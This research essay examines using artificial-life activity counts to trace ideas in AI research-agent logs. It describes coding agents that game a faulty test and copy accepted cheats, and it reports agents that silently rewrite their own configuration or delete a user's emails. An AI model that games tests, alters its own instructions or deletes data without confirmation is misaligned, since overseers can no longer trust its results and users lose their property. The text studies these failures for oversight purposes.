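At least one system described as an AI scientist already uses an activity statistic, but applies it to the worlds it studies, not to its own ideas. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for varied behaviour in Flow-Lenia, a version of Lenia that conserves matter and lets each portion of matter carry its own rules. The AI scientist is a search algorithm with no language model. It picks a random target, such as high activity with low compressibility, finds the earlier simulation that came closest, changes that simulation's settings and runs it again.

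The components are the sets of rules that matter carries. If pᵢ(t) is the share of all matter carrying rule set i at time t, activity increases by (pᵢ(t) − pᵢ(t−1))² when that share grows and otherwise stays the same. This measure, from Droop and Hickinbotham, gives higher scores to components that spread quickly, while older counters give higher scores to components that have existed longer. The search covered much more varied behaviour than random settings did, filling 576 cells of a grid of possible outcomes, compared with 205 for random settings.

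Two of the technical results matter when applying such a count to a log. First, the value depends on how often the researcher measures. A rule set that grows from 10% to 50% of all matter between two measurements adds 0.4² = 0.16, but the same growth measured after each rise of ten percentage points adds only 4 × 0.1² = 0.04. Michel and colleagues found that the ranking of the versions they compared stayed the same at every interval they tried, so comparisons are safer than absolute values. Second, in 1,680 further simulations of different sizes and lengths, total activity rose with both size and length, while activity per unit of matter and time generally fell. A long log could likewise have a higher total than a short one simply because it is longer.

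One could apply an activity count to the AI scientist's own ideas by recording how often each earlier simulation serves as the starting point for a new one. But Michel and colleagues mention a known failure in which this kind of search keeps returning to the same few simulations and stalls. Those simulations would then have the highest activity counts because the search was stuck.

### An illustration with forty ideas

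In an invented example, an agent holds four ideas about how to improve a model. In each round it tests all four, keeps two and adds two new ones. In a log of 23 rounds, forty ideas enter early enough that they could be tested in at least five rounds.

If the agent kept ideas at random, each would have a 2/4 chance of surviving a round. The chance of surviving five rounds would be (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, so luck alone would produce 40 × 1/32 = 1.25 five-round survivors on average. Suppose the real log contains six. The surplus is 4.75, which suggests that the agent preferred some ideas to others. (The component-normalised activity that Channon used for Geb would make the same correction idea by idea, subtracting half a point on average for each round.)

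This shadow takes little compute because it only reshuffles the agent's decisions to keep or drop ideas. It does not account for later ideas depending on earlier ones. If the agent had dropped its best idea in round 2, it would never have thought of the refinements it added in round 6. A full shadow would need a second agent that runs experiments on randomly kept ideas, which could take as much compute as the original run.

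Now change the log in three ways, one at a time.

| Log | Ideas counted | Five-round survivors | Expected by luck | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 6 | 1.25 | 4.75 |
| One survivor relabelled as ten ideas | 49 | 15 | 1.53 | 13.47 |
| One more idea kept because of a false result | 40 | 7 | 1.25 | 5.75 |
| A new kind of result that no label covers | 40 | 6 | 1.25 | 4.75 |

In the relabelled log, the agent describes one of its surviving ideas, a lower learning rate, as ten ideas with slightly different values, and keeps or drops all ten together. The surplus almost triples although the agent has done nothing new. The calculation is wrong because it counts the ten as separate successes, when the agent made only one decision each round about whether to keep them. Canon's patents inflated the citation count in a similar way. Relabelling can also have the opposite effect. If the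 agent gives an idea a new name every round, the count records a series of ideas that each disappear after one round, instead of one idea that lasted.

A judge model could merge labels that mean the same thing, but somebody has to decide how similar two ideas must be to count as one. Buchanan and colleagues could discount a company's citations of its own patents because the patent office records who owns each patent. An agent's log has no similar record of which labels refer to the same idea.

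A bug makes a useless idea look good, so the agent keeps it for five rounds, and this false result raises the surplus by one. The count correctly records that the agent chose to keep the idea, but it can't show that the reason was bad, because the shadow randomises the agent's choices and leaves the faulty measurement in place. The error would grow if follow-up experiments also added to the count, since agents in some of the logs that Shi and colleagues examined nearly always built on false wins.

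Noise can produce a surplus even if the agent never has a good idea. Suppose all forty ideas are worthless, but a single noisy test of each makes one in ten look like an improvement, and the agent keeps those ideas for five rounds without retesting them. About four ideas would survive, compared with 1.25 if the agent kept ideas at random. The log would appear to show selection for good ideas when the agent had only selected lucky measurements. Repeating the tests would expose most of these ideas, so counting only the rounds in which an idea passed a repeated test would be much more informative, though it would require more experiments.

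In the last case, the agent discovers a mistake in its test data, which means the score it has been improving doesn't measure what everyone thought. This could be the most valuable result in the log, but the count doesn't change because the labels cover only methods for raising the score. Stepney and Hickinbotham had the same difficulty with Stringmol's password checks. Somebody has to notice the discovery without help from the count. A log has the advantage of preserving the agent's words, so they can then add a label for the discovery and count it from the round in which it first appeared.

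### When the idea that spreads is a cheat

Bedau suggested increasing a component's counter according to its age, its share of the population or how often organisms use it, depending on which tends to correlate with adaptive value in the system being studied. In a group of research agents, all three can correlate with cheating.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test how cheating spreads. Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment before running it. The agents received programming problems with one visible test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example by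 returning the wrong answer for that one input.

In most experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. These results all come from the same model, gpt-5.6-luna, though from different experiments:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
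| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The AI reviewer had rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, which fits the large difference the label made. But agents whose honest attempts keep failing can also find a working method in the record, which may be why many copied a cheat labeled as rejected.

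An activity count would register the cheat as a success, even with a shadow subtracted. In one experiment, agents saw an unlabelled record of work by six teammates, one of whom had cheated. If every agent had copied a teammate at random, about 13 of 80 would have cheated, but 61 did. Although some agents invent the cheat themselves after seeing honest teammates fail, only 14% did so in a separate experiment, too few to account for the difference. Comparison with the shadow would correctly show that agents were selecting the cheat, which they did because it passed the check.

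The result also depends on the choice of component. In the experiment where Vaid examined this, every cheating agent wrote its own code, so a count of exact programs would record a stream of new components, none of which lasted. A count of methods would instead record one highly successful component, and neither count would reveal the cheating.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. Each network contained one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest work. On one programming problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the experiment, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Not all of the cheating was copied, because 11% of the 191 other agents in a network is about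 21 and the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of the first cheats must have had another source. A count that only tracks a method's share of the population can't distinguish copying from independent invention.

When the planted honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, cheating reached only 12% after three rounds. In the experiment with six teammates, one warning cut the number of cheats from 61 to 12, and a second cut it to 2. But once the check had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. An activity count would undervalue these warnings, because an agent posts a warning once and, if it works, nobody needs to use it again, while a cheat gains activity each time another agent adopts it.

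The evidence has limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test. Cheating didn't spread on the other problem used in the networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But one clear case is enough to show that a behavior can persist and spread without being worthwhile, and Vaid found the effect in every OpenAI model tested.

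### What safety researchers ask of open-ended systems

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, explain why an open-ended search can depart from what its designers wanted. They distinguish between the ideal objective the designer hopes for, the explicit incentives the designer builds into the search, and the incentives of the agents the search produces. In biological evolution, the explicit incentive is to survive and reproduce, but evolution also gave humans desires such as hunger, which once helped them survive but now contributes to obesity. In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentive is usually a direct translation of the objective, whereas in open-ended search it is often only a guess about which pressures will eventually lead to something valuable.

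An activity count measures what these pressures have preserved. In Vaid's teams, the ideal objective was correct code, but the explicit incentive was to pass the visible tests. The count would show which methods persisted under that incentive, and a person would still have to check whether those methods served the goal of correct code.

Ecoffet and colleagues don't want designers to remove every such departure. They argue that much of what people value, including justice and creativity, exists because humans can pursue more than reproduction. Tight control might prevent an open-ended system from producing anything comparably good. But the same freedom allows harmful departures, and they consider how to balance creativity and control an open research question. They also ask how predictable such a process is. Stephen Jay Gould argued that if evolution started again, human-level intelligence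 would probably not reappear. Ecoffet and colleagues say the evidence from isolated continents, convergent evolution and laboratory experiments doesn't yet settle the question.

In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) develop these concerns for systems built on language models. They adopt Hughes and colleagues' definition, under which an open-ended system always eventually produces something more surprising, and infer that its harms will be hard to foresee. An observer can call an output acceptably safe when its expected harm, given what the observer knows so far, is below some threshold. Approving one output doesn't show that later ones will be acceptably safe, so safety checks have to continue for as long as the system runs.

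The need for continuing checks is well supported, but a system can be surprising without being harmful. A system that proves ever more surprising theorems about prime numbers might have no way to hurt anyone, except through what people do with the theorems. Novelty makes harm harder to predict only if the system can produce harmful things. Restricting what an agent can do may therefore help even when nobody can predict what it will discover.

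Hughes and colleagues treat solving the safety problems as a minimum requirement for any open-ended system worth building. They want safety and open-endedness research to proceed together, because the right solutions may depend on how the system works. Sheth and colleagues put more weight on timing and want researchers to address the risks before large-scale deployment.

Four of the needs in these two position papers bear directly on a research log:

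| What an overseer needs | What an activity count provides |
|---|---|
| To foresee harmful results | Very little from one run; repeated runs could show whether the same ideas keep taking hold |
| To update guidance as the agent changes | A sign that its habits have changed, if someone is tracking the right component |
| To check that it pursues what people want | A list of what it keeps, with no verdict on whether it should |
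| To trace how a result came about | The times at which each idea appeared, spread and disappeared |

An activity count is most useful for tracing where a result came from. Sheth and colleagues point out that open-ended systems are hard to reproduce, because a small early difference can send two runs in different directions. An overseer therefore can't rely on rerunning the agent to find a result's origin. If the agent writes its ideas down, a count linked to steps in the log would show when an idea entered and which later experiments used it, much as citations let researchers reconstruct the family tree of an invention.

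Sheth and colleagues describe a reported case in which an activity count might have helped. An agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on a user's computer, scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file. Its behaviour drifted, and nobody noticed for two weeks. If someone had treated each line of that file as a component, a new counter would have started on the first night and kept rising. The count wouldn't have shown whether the new instructions were harmful, but it would have shown the user where to look.

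In another reported case, an OpenClaw agent began deleting a user's emails after its software compressed a long conversation and dropped an instruction to ask for confirmation first. The important change was the loss of that instruction, but activity statistics mainly track components that survive, and losing one barely changes the total. An overseer who knew in advance that the instruction mattered could have set an alarm for when its counter stopped.
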